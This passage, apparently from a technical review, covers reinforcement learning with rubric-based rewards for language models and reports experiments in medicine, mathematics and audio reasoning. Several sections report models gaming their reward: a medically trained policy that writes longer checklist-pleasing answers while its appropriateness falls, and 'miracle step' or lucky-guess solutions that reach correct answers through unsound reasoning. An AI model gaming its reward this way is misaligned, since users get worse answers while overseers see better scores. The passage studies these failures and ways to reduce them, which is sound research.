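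This was a single run. The same judge scored the training and the held-out questions, so some of the rise to 71.7% could come from the model learning what this judge scores highly. The GPQA result does not have that problem, though the starting score was about what guessing would give. The experiment included no comparison model trained on a yes-or-no reward or on one overall rating, so it is better evidence for training on rubrics in general than for partial credit.

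### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per question and gpt-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, which grades responses against criteria written by clinicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond. Two of their comparison rewards used a judge without a rubric. In Simple-Likert, the judge rates the response from 1 to 10, given only the question and the response. In Reference-Likert, the judge is also given the reference answer.

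In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) published at the ICLR conference, the best rubric method beats direct Likert ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains. The preprint put them at 28% and 13%, and it lists the scores behind them:

| Reward in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
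| Simple-Likert | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Reference-Likert | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Explicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Explicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Implicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Implicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The large gains are over Simple-Likert, whose judge scores responses without a reference answer. The rubrics contain information from the reference answers, so this comparison mixes the benefit of a checklist with the benefit of knowing the answer. Reference-Likert is a fairer comparison because its judge sees the reference answer. The best rubric method beats it by 0.3 points on HealthBench and 0.8 on GPQA-Diamond. Both methods' GPQA-Diamond scores varied by about four points between repeated evaluations, so the 0.8-point lead is very weak evidence that the rubric method is better. For this model and judge, turning a reference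 answer into a rubric worked about as well as showing the judge the reference answer.

HealthBench is also a favorable test for this method, since it scores responses against a list of criteria, much as the training did. Multiple-choice questions are less similar to the training reward, and the gains on them were smaller and less certain.

Rubrics may be more useful when the judge is weak. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 good responses to health questions, had o3 write a worse version of each, and asked judges of different sizes to rate both. With a rubric, judges more often rated the better response higher, and the smallest judges improved most. The gains varied less regularly with judge size when these judges provided the reward. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding rubrics raised the policy's HealthBench score from 22.0% to 26.7%, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge the score rose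 only from 24.9% to 25.0%.

The exact weights seem to matter little, at least for implicit aggregation. In a separate set of runs, policies trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%, compared with 37.6% without the weights and 38.4% without the pitfalls. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 35.6%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls did not help because a language model has trouble predicting another model's mistakes.

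Nominal weights can also mislead when the judge gives graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judge may separate good responses from bad ones by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. Two criteria with equal weights then have unequal effects on the reward, even if the judge ranks the responses correctly on both.

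### When easy criteria make up for a missing decision

Implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation in all four of the preprint's comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's ability to balance the criteria differently for each question. Later work suggests, more specifically, that explicit aggregation does worse because a sum rewards the policy for collecting easy points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with explicit aggregation. Coverage, measured by the ordinary HealthBench score, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, measured by a separate set of criteria on which physicians had agreed, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria included whether the response states clearly that the user needs emergency care. Two judges that compared the responses without any rubric preferred the model from before this training, one in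 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. Length was more a symptom of the problem than its cause, because cutting the answers by 42% barely changed their appropriateness.

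The incentive is visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the explicit reward changed. Naming an extra concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase.

They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the scores were combined. Scoring the whole list at once, as in implicit aggregation, recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. Grouping related criteria, so that a group counts only if the response meets all of them, recovered a third of it. In the bicarbonate example, the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the overcorrection pitfall could form a group worth 2.5 of the 5.2 points. A response without the dose would then lose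 all 2.5 points instead of 1.0.

The full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, better than explicit aggregation on both but still far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Part of the problem must therefore lie elsewhere, perhaps in what the criteria leave out. The damage also depended on the domain. In creative writing and general dialogue, the judges without rubrics preferred the model trained with explicit aggregation.

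A stricter remedy is to make the essential criteria compulsory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if the response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. Three of the four bicarbonate responses would get zero, including the one with the right dose, because it doesn't show the formula. The policy could no longer make up for a missing dose by meeting other criteria, but it would also lose most of the partial credit that justified using a rubric. The method in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) is less strict. It builds a graph of how the criteria depend on one another and uses it to adjust each score.

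### Rubrics for problems that already have answers

In mathematics the final answer is usually easy to check, so rubrics serve to check the reasoning instead. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use them to find false positives, which are solutions with a right answer and unsound reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers alone. Four annotators then studied its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the false positives into six types.

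| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes several confused steps, then the correct x = 1003 from nowhere | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
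| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

These types differ a lot in seriousness. The most common type includes omissions that many teachers would overlook, while a Miracle Step means that the written reasoning did not produce the answer. Rollout B in the baker example, whose two arithmetic errors cancel, would count as outcome irrelevance.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling the answer when it produced a Miracle Step. To test this, they made it answer with no reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other false positives. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Memorization from pretraining would explain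 the result, but so might a rough sense of what the answer should look like. The researchers describe the link as a correlation.

### Training a small model to grade with rubrics

Their Rubric Reward Model applies a rubric to a solution and returns a score from 0 to 10, which makes it a form of implicit aggregation. They built it in three phases. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, covering the strategy, the calculations and the logical links to the conclusion. The researchers instructed it to target the six types of failure and to accept any valid method. They dropped problems on which Gemini's answer differed from the reference answer.

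Gemini then scored a range of solutions against these rubrics. When people checked 1,320 of the scores, they judged 12 too high and 7 too low. Finally, the team trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

The small model can then grade every rollout without further calls to Gemini.

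They compared the Rubric Reward Model with two alternatives at spotting false positives, using F1, which combines the share of false positives a method finds with the share of the solutions it flags that are false positives. The Rubric Reward Model scored 0.69, a general process reward model scored 0.38, and an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model given only a description of the six types scored 0.55. The six descriptions are the same for every problem, so the last result bears on whether general criteria can replace rubrics. But the Rubric Reward Model was also trained on Gemini's scores, and the model with the six descriptions was not, so the difference of 0.14 can't be attributed to the rubrics alone. Even the best grader was not reliable, since 17.6% of the solutions it gave a perfect 10 were false positives.

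### How much the reasoning improved

Mang and colleagues then used PPO to train two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps. One copy received a reward for the final answer, and the other received the rubric score instead. The main measure, Verified Pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. It closely resembles CoT-Pass@K, which Wen and colleagues proposed.

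On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the answer-trained model and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one. Ordinary Pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, was also higher for the rubric-trained model, at about 84% compared with about 58%. The rubric-trained model did better on all four benchmarks, by both measures and at every number of attempts. Rewarding the reasoning therefore did not make right answers less likely, even though no program checked the answers during training. The most dramatic figures depend on allowing about a thousand attempts, so they reflect what a model can sometimes do more than what a user would normally see.

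Miracle Steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more places for a harmless error.

In one of their examples, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The answer-trained model counted each of the three steps in a round as a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It got the right answer only because two rounds always return a point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model proved that fact and used it correctly, then made a sign error while double-checking the result. Both solutions count as false positives, but the rubric-trained model's reasoning is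 much better.

The 71% figure leaves out some failures. Mang and colleagues did not count errors in solutions to which Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, reasoning that a rubric reward could not correct them. Their human labels suggest a smaller change overall. Among the labelled solutions with correct answers, 152 of 403 (38%) from the answer-trained model were unsound, compared with 153 of 457 (33%) from the rubric-trained one. The rubric reward appears to have changed the kinds of errors more than it reduced their frequency, although this sample includes many problems easier than those in AIME.

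Gemini does not seem to have favoured the rubric-trained model when grading solutions, which was another concern because it had also written the rubrics. It wrongly rejected 17% of that model's sound solutions and 16% of the answer-trained model's. It accepted 1 of 153 unsound solutions from the rubric-trained model, compared with 8 of 152 from the answer-trained one.

Gemini's contribution to the training is harder to isolate. The rubric-trained model learned from a grader that drew on the judgments of a much stronger model, while the comparison model learned only from whether its answers were right. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may come partly from Gemini rather than from the rubrics. A direct test would have Gemini grade the reasoning without a rubric, but they estimated that this would take about 200 calls per problem, compared with one to write a rubric, and could not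 afford it.

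## What it takes to write a rubric for every problem

To train with rubrics, someone has to write criteria for each problem, usually based on a trusted answer or solution, and a judge has to apply them to every rollout. The criteria and the trusted answer have to be produced only once per problem, but the judging is repeated every time the policy attempts it. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the work of writing criteria, but most of them still need a known answer, and some add to the work of judging.

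### Criteria written by experts

Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, nearly ten per conversation (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*). The medical dataset in Rubrics as Rewards has four times as many questions and more than 150,000 criteria. To write the criteria for that one training set, physicians would have had to produce three times as many as they did for HealthBench.

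ComplexConstraints, a smaller expert dataset described by Mehta and colleagues, has 1,000 training tasks, such as scheduling and business writing, that impose many requirements at once. Each task has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19. A domain expert drafts the task and a reference response, an author writes the criteria against that response, and a second expert reviews them. If they disagree, a senior reviewer decides.

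The author also tests each criterion on the judge. They grade a response by hand and check that the judge agrees, then edit the response so that the correct verdict flips and check that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants counted.

After training on about 900 of the tasks, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on held-out tasks, up from 57.9%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training. The trained model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two instruction-following benchmarks from other groups. But this was a single run, with no comparison model trained on machine-written criteria for the same tasks, so it doesn't show that experts had to write the criteria. The researchers work at Surge AI,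 which sells human-written training data.

### How much judging a rubric needs

In Rubrics as Rewards, writing the rubrics takes one call per question, but explicit aggregation needs 120 verdicts per question, or about 2.4 million for one pass through the 20,166 medical questions. A task with 19 criteria, the median in ComplexConstraints, would need 304 verdicts for 16 rollouts.

A judge can grade a rollout against a whole rubric in one call, which cuts the 2.4 million calls to about 323,000. It still has to read every rollout, and each can be thousands of tokens long.

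A smaller judge may also be good enough, since the rubric specifies what to look for. Xie and colleagues tested this with their own method, which gives rubric credit to individual steps. The trained policy averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks with a 20-billion-parameter judge, 71.0% with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 70.9% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. All three beat a policy trained on the same rubrics without step-level credit, which averaged 69.0%.

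### What a reference answer contributes

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the rubric and whether the writer has a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluated it on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards used implicit aggregation.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
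| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on references | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had references. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to mean much, since what appears to be the same setup scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. The physicians' rubrics even had an advantage, because physicians also wrote the test's criteria. If a trusted answer already exists, there seems to be little reason to also pay an expert to write criteria, though an expert may have written that answer.

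Removing the references lowered the score by 3.9 points. Rubrics written without references still did 8.1 points better than a judge rating responses unaided, and about as well as a judge with a reference but no rubric. Combining references and rubrics was clearly better here than using either alone, whereas in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, rubrics barely beat showing the judge the reference. The training questions in that experiment came from other medical datasets, so part of the benefit of rubrics may depend on how closely the training resembles the test.

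The score also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. Without references, training with GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for o3-mini's and 31.9% for those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A capable rubric writer can apparently make up for much of the missing reference, at least in medicine, where GPT-4o has far more knowledge than the policy being trained. The experiment doesn't cover problems that no available model can solve, where a rubric would be a guess about which steps matter.

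Mehta and colleagues point to evidence that model-written rubrics are much worse than Gunjal and colleagues' result suggests. On the RubricBench benchmark, the same judge was roughly 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. The two results can both be true, because RubricBench measures the accuracy of the judging, while Gunjal and colleagues measured the policy that came out of training. A reward with many errors can still train a policy well if the errors mostly average out, but it is less likely to if they all favour the same kind of bad response.

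### Contrasting right and wrong solutions

In mathematics the reference is often just a number, with no steps shown. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem several times and used a program to sort the solutions by comparing their answers with the answer key. They then gave GPT-5 the solutions, labelled as correct or flawed, along with the true answer, and had it write a rubric of at most eight lines based on the differences between the two groups.

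The resulting corpus covers 16,560 problems, with an average of 7.53 items each. About 4.6 of these are key steps and 1.3 are pitfalls. Some problems also have a bonus item for an especially elegant approach, and every rubric checks the final answer. One problem gives the equations x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Its rubric has three key steps:

1. Multiply the equations to get (x + 1/y)(y + 1/x) = 12.
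2. Expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy).
3. Subtract 2 to get 10.

The pitfall is forgetting the 2. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric writers had to predict such mistakes. Here GPT-5 can look at actual mistakes, though they are its own and not those of the much weaker policy. If GPT-5 solves a problem correctly every time, there are none.

The example also shows how a correct rubric can be too narrow. A student could instead solve for x, getting (3 ± √6)/2, then find that xy is 5 ± 2√6 and add its reciprocal to get 10. This solution is sound but takes none of the three key steps, so a judge that applied the rubric literally would give it credit only for the answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may favour GPT-5's preferred methods. On 100 rollouts from training, correct ones met 74.2% of the key steps and incorrect ones 24.7%, so the key steps are informative, even though correct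 solutions missed about a quarter of them.

Gemini-3-Flash checked 51,583 of the items and judged 98.0% of them valid, meaning correct, relevant and properly labelled. This check would not catch the narrowness above, because all three steps are correct and relevant. The 98.0% figure is also less precise than it looks, because two of the researchers agreed with Gemini only 92% of the time on a sample of 100 items. That 8% disagreement rate is four times the 2% of items Gemini rejected.

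With this method, people don't have to write criteria or full reference solutions. It still needs an answer key or an equivalent, such as the tests Xie and colleagues used for 12,000 programming problems. It also needs a strong model to solve each problem several times, and it doesn't reduce the amount of judging. With eight rollouts per problem, one pass through the mathematics corpus requires about a million verdicts.

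More rubrics seemed to help. Xie and colleagues trained on random subsets of the corpus for one pass each, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22.3% with 1,000 problems to 37.2% with 16,000. But training also took longer on the larger subsets, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from having more rubrics.

### Collecting the steps that correct solutions share

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws its criteria from the policy's own successful attempts at problems with images, such as geometry diagrams. A lightly trained version of the policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attempts each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the right answer, a language model compares the successful ones and lists the steps they have in common. The idea is that a step found in most correct solutions is probably necessary, while a step found in only one may be a mistake or a detour.

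One of their problems is to find how many rhombuses with sides of 0.4 units make up a folding door 8 units wide. One solution divides 8 by 0.4 to get 20. Another does the same division, halves the result to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then states that the correct number should be 20. Comparing the two would keep only the division.

This removes the need for a human writer and a reference solution. Jia and colleagues say it also avoids relying on a stronger teacher, which is only partly true. The 7-billion-parameter policy writes the solutions, and a 120-billion-parameter model extracts the common steps. The larger model never sees the images, so it can't solve the problems for the policy, but it is probably better than the policy at recognizing a sensible step.

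The method's main limitation is that it produced rubrics for only 26,144 of 38,870 problems (67.3%), and most of the rest are hard for the policy. A rubric requires four successes in eight attempts, which has a 64% chance of happening if the policy solves the problem half the time, but only an 11% chance if it solves it a quarter of the time. Agreement among correct solutions is also an imperfect guide. If most of the successful attempts guess the same formula, the guess becomes a criterion, and training then rewards it both for the answer and for the reasoning.

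A trainer may not need a rubric for every problem, however. When Jia and colleagues used rubrics for only 20% of the training problems and rewarded only the answer on the rest, the policy still clearly outperformed one trained without rubrics. Using rubrics for more of the problems improved it further.

They also measured what the rubrics add to a judge. Their strict accuracy measure counts a right answer only if it matches the conclusion of the model's reasoning. The second solution to the door problem might not meet that requirement.

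| Reward in training | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Answer and a judge without rubrics | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| Answer and a judge with rubrics | 55.3% | 53.2% |

The judge alone raised strict accuracy by 2.4 points, and the rubrics added another 3.8. Strict accuracy measures whether the reasoning and the answer agree, not whether the steps are correct, so the rubrics may have improved the reasoning by more or less than the 3.8 points suggest.

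The judging is fairly light. The rubrics average 3.5 criteria, and the judge applies them all in one call per rollout. It doesn't need the image, because the rubric already states what a solution should find there. Even so, each training step took about 40% longer than with answer rewards alone.

### Rewriting rubrics as the policy improves

Writing a rubric once may not be enough, because as the policy improves, more of the criteria stop distinguishing between its rollouts. Several groups therefore rewrite rubrics during training.

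*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioRubrics, a method that uses Gemini-3.1-Pro to write and update rubrics for 40,176 questions about audio clips. Before training, Gemini writes an initial rubric for each question, using the clip, the question and the answer. At every training step, it compares the eight new rollouts for each question, proposes more criteria, judges all the rollouts against all the criteria, and assigns new weights. The method discards any criterion on which all eight rollouts get the same verdict. People don't have to write the rubrics, but the method still needs a known answer to each question and a frontier model running throughout training.

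### Rubrics the policy writes for itself

A cheaper option is for the policy to write the criteria. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, published such a method in February 2026 under the name RLCER. One model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. As the reasoner it solves problems, and as the rubric writer it produces criteria for judging the chain of thought. Each training step works as follows for a given question:

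1. The reasoner writes eight solutions.
2. For each solution, the rubric writer reads the question and that solution, then proposes 5 to 15 criteria. Each is worth up to 5 points, or costs up to 5 if it describes a flaw.
3. A separate 4-billion-parameter judge, which does not change during training, decides whether each of the eight solutions meets each criterion.
4. The method keeps only the criteria that pass a validity test.
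5. The reasoner earns +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a score between 0 and 1 for its reasoning. The rubric writer earns the fraction of its criteria that passed the test, plus a point for correct formatting.

The reasoning score is the sum of the points for the valid criteria that a solution meets, rescaled so that the lowest possible total is 0 and the highest is 1. Training in both roles updates the same weights. Sheng and colleagues train with PPO because GRPO compares rollouts from the same prompt, and the rubric writer's prompt contains a different solution each time.

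The validity test is the most original part. A criterion passes if some solutions meet it and others don't, and if the correlation between meeting it and having the right answer is above 0.2. Suppose four of the eight solutions are right. A criterion met by three right solutions and one wrong one has a correlation of 0.5 and passes. A criterion met by two right and two wrong solutions has a correlation of 0 and fails. A criterion met by all eight also fails.

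Eight solutions are a small sample, though. If four are right and an irrelevant criterion fits four of the eight at random, it passes 24% of the time (17 out of 70). These false passes should partly cancel out over many questions, but they add noise. When all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, there is no correlation to compute and no criterion can pass, so the method can't help with a question that the policy never solves.

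To check that the criteria carry useful information, Sheng and colleagues trained a policy on the reasoning score alone, with no reward for the answer. Its accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose steadily. A control policy that got random scores between 0 and 1 didn't improve, and its accuracy dropped suddenly at around 200 steps. The comparison rules out the possibility that even a random reward would have produced the gains.

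This run doesn't show that the policy can learn without known answers. The validity test compares every criterion with the answer key, so the answers still determined what the policy was rewarded for. A criterion does best on this test when all correct solutions meet it and no incorrect ones do, and the simplest such criterion would state the right answer. The rubric writer doesn't have the answer key, but its reward favors criteria that predict which solutions are correct, even if those criteria don't describe good reasoning.

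Adding the reasoning score to the answer reward produced modest gains. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% over seven mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 46.9% for answer rewards alone, and the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9%, compared with 42.1%. These benchmarks score only answers, so they do not show whether the reasoning became sounder. Rewarding the rubric writer seemed to matter. With that reward, the correlation between its criteria and correct answers rose during training. Without it, the correlation stayed flat and the criteria became easier to satisfy.

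With RLCER, people don't need to write criteria, and neither does an outside model once training has begun. Before then, RLCER depends on Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, a stronger model from ByteDance, for 20,000 example solutions and 20,000 example rubrics. The judge was also trained on Doubao's verdicts. Sheng and colleagues took this approach because even the finished version of Qwen3-8B did not always follow the instructions for the two roles.

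Judging takes much more work than with a fixed rubric. Eight rubrics of 5 to 15 criteria, each applied to eight solutions, require 320 to 960 verdicts per question. The policy also has to write the eight rubrics. Sheng and colleagues list the extra training time as a limitation but don't say how large it is.

The main example from Sheng and colleagues raises doubts about how specific the criteria are. The year 2013 uses four consecutive digits (0, 1, 2 and 3), and the problem asks how many later years before 10,000 also use four consecutive digits. The answer is 149. The policy answered 131 because, for the two lowest sets of digits, it counted only the years beginning with 2 and left out 18 that begin with 3 or 4. The rubric rewards a clear structure and avoiding repeated work, and it deducts points for listing cases by hand and for not checking edge cases. Sheng and colleagues say that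 the criterion about listing by hand identifies the key problem, but it describes a risky habit rather than the mistake, and none of the five criteria mentions the missing years.

The prompt for the rubric writer may explain this. It specifies five categories of criteria, and four of them (planning, checking for errors, clarity and efficiency) are the same for every problem. Many of the resulting criteria are general standards reworded for the specific problem.

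### Writing criteria without a known answer

All of these automatic methods use a known answer to guide the rubric writer, sort the solutions or test the criteria, except the one that writes rubrics from the question alone. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to improve on that method by testing each criterion on made-up responses.

When a model proposes a criterion, the method generates a response that meets it, then edits that response so that it no longer does. A second model compares the two versions. If it prefers the original, the criterion may be useful, but the edit may also have damaged the response in other ways. The method therefore also runs the test in reverse, generating the best response it can that doesn't meet the criterion, then editing that response so that it does. It keeps the criterion only if the second model prefers the version that meets it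 in both comparisons.

In one example, the problem is to identify which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is to check the options in at least two separate steps. The method rejects this criterion because a response can be just as good with one step, which says that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Removing all the steps from a good response would not reveal this, because the bare answer that remains looks worse. Rejecting unnecessary criteria also reduces the amount of judging, since each criterion needs a verdict for every rollout.

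Yang and colleagues added plausible but harmful criteria to rubrics from public benchmarks and asked models to pick the better version. Models did better when they compared example responses than when they compared the rubrics themselves. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time from the rubric text and 91% from example responses.

The method needs neither an expert nor a reference answer, but each proposed criterion requires several extra responses, checks and comparisons. It also depends on a model that can identify the better of two responses without being given the answer. That is easy when the question is whether 29 is prime, but if a model could reliably do it for research-level proofs, most of the problem of grading them would already be solved.

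## One set of criteria for every problem

If a judge could recognize sound reasoning without help, the trainer could replace the rubrics for individual problems with a few general criteria, such as that each step follows from earlier ones and that the reasoning supports the answer. Experiments with general criteria have given conflicting results. In one, a judge with a four-item checklist worked no better than a judge with no criteria. In another, adding one question about the reasoning to the answer check raised average accuracy by about four points.

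### A checklist about good responses

The negative result comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who tested a method called RaR-Predefined alongside their prompt-specific rubrics. It uses the same four criteria for every prompt:

- The response has no factual errors or made-up information.
- It answers all essential parts of the question in enough detail.
- It is concise.
- It meets the user's practical needs and gives information they can act on.

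The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria it meets. In the preprint, a model trained this way scored 24.7% on HealthBench, compared with 24.9% for one trained on a judge's ratings without criteria and 31.9% for the best method with prompt-specific rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores were 34.9%, 34.1% and 38.6%, in the same order.

Gunjal and colleagues attribute the poor result to the lack of context about the particular prompt. The bicarbonate question shows how this could happen. A response that calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it is concise, complete and easy to act on, so it would get full marks unless the judge recognized that the dose was dangerous. The question's own rubric gives the judge the right first dose, about 150 mEq.

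However, the best rubric method also used implicit aggregation, while RaR-Predefined, the general checklist, adds up separate verdicts. It scored 0.9 and 5.1 points lower on HealthBench than the two prompt-specific methods that add up verdicts in the same way, and slightly higher than both on GPQA-Diamond.

A second experiment, which used HealthBench prompts for training, gives a better idea of what the general criteria lacked. The model scored 29.0% when trained with the general criteria, compared with 23.9% with a judge that had no criteria and 37.2% with full rubrics. It scored 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing reference answers. This suggests that fitting the criteria to the prompt accounts for about three of the eight points between general criteria and full rubrics, and the information in the reference answers for the other five. That split is an inference from separate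 experiments in the same paper.

All of these figures are from the preprint. In an outside summary of Gunjal and colleagues' conference version, RaR-Predefined scores only 12.5% on HealthBench, which would make the general checklist much worse than no criteria. But the summary may contain errors, because its scores imply that the best rubric method beat the plain judge by 22%, while Gunjal and colleagues' abstract reports a gain of 31%.

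None of the four criteria concerns whether one step follows from another, so the experiment provides little evidence about general criteria for reasoning. The conciseness criterion may have lowered the HealthBench score, since HealthBench gives credit for covering many specific points.

### One more question for the answer checker

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, tested a general criterion that does concern reasoning. For each rollout, their judge decides whether the final answer matches the reference and whether the derivation is sound and consistent with that answer. The reward is

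R = O × C

where O is 1 if the answer is right and C is 1 if the judge accepts the derivation. A rollout earns 1 only if it passes both checks.

The second check is meant to catch what Wang and colleagues call lucky guesses. Human annotators examined several models' responses to 2,500 science and mathematics questions and found that 17.0% reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. For example, a model asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 2 might use the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and get 4π, which is also the area. A judge can see that the formula is wrong without a rubric.

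The grading instructions published with PRIME are the same for every problem. They require the judge to presume that a derivation is correct unless it contains a contradiction or an error of logic, calculation or fact. The judge also receives a reference answer, but this is usually just the final result, so the judge has to work out what the steps should look like. A response that shows no working counts as having a correct derivation, so a policy could pass the second check by leaving out its reasoning.

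Wang and colleagues trained two base models for 300 steps with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. In the comparison runs, the same judge checked only the answer.

| Benchmark | 8B, answer only | 8B, answer and derivation | 14B, answer only | 14B, answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.0% | 29.6% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.6% | 30.7% |
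| Beyond-AIME | 7.9% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.2% | 45.5% | 45.2% | 50.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 26.9% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| MATH-500 | 83.2% | 86.4% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.9% | 66.1% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| Average | 37.12% | 41.70% | 43.15% | 47.07% |

Scores rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons, most on competition mathematics. These benchmarks check only final answers, so the gains show that the models got better at solving problems but are only indirect evidence that their reasoning became sounder.

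The exception is the larger model's drop of almost ten points on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The derivation check may not be the cause. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model with other judges and checkers, its SuperGPQA scores ranged from 28.2% to 40.5%, and it scored lowest when trained with a program that checks only answers. Something else, perhaps how the model formats its answers, seems to affect scores on this benchmark.

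The gains depended heavily on the judge. The smaller policy averaged 41.3% when GPT-OSS-20B replaced GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, almost as high as before. It averaged 37.2% with Qwen3-8B and only 34.4% with Qwen3-4B. When GPT-OSS-120B checked only the answers, the policy averaged 37.1%, so using a weak judge to check both answers and derivations was no better than using a strong one to check answers alone. Weak judges also make more mistakes when comparing answers, so their errors in judging derivations may explain only part of the difference.

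Even the best of these judges missed many flawed derivations. Wang and colleagues had 18 experts label a benchmark of 2,530 responses, and GPT-OSS-120B caught only 45.9% of the lucky guesses in it. It probably catches more in ordinary training, because the benchmark contains only responses that it had graded inconsistently over eight attempts. Still, a judge's verdicts can evidently help even if it is unreliable on the hardest cases.

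A similar experiment on questions about images found a much smaller benefit. *Genesis* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a judge that scores its reasoning steps for logical validity, completeness and consistency. Compared with answer-only rewards on the same data, training with the judge raised scores on six of seven benchmarks by between 0.05 and 2.24 points and left the seventh unchanged, for an average gain of 0.8. The model beat its untrained version by 18.6 points on MMMU-Pro, but answer-only training produced nearly all of that gain.

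The criteria in *Genesis* are also partly specific to each problem. To score completeness, the judge compares each step with a reference reasoning chain for that question, which the researchers generated along with the training images. The judge had more information about each problem than PRIME's judge did, but the gain was smaller, possibly because the reasoning score was only one part of a weighted sum in which the answer counted most, whereas PRIME withholds the whole reward when the derivation fails.

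### One standard for every proof

An answer check is no use for proofs, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to grade them all by one standard:

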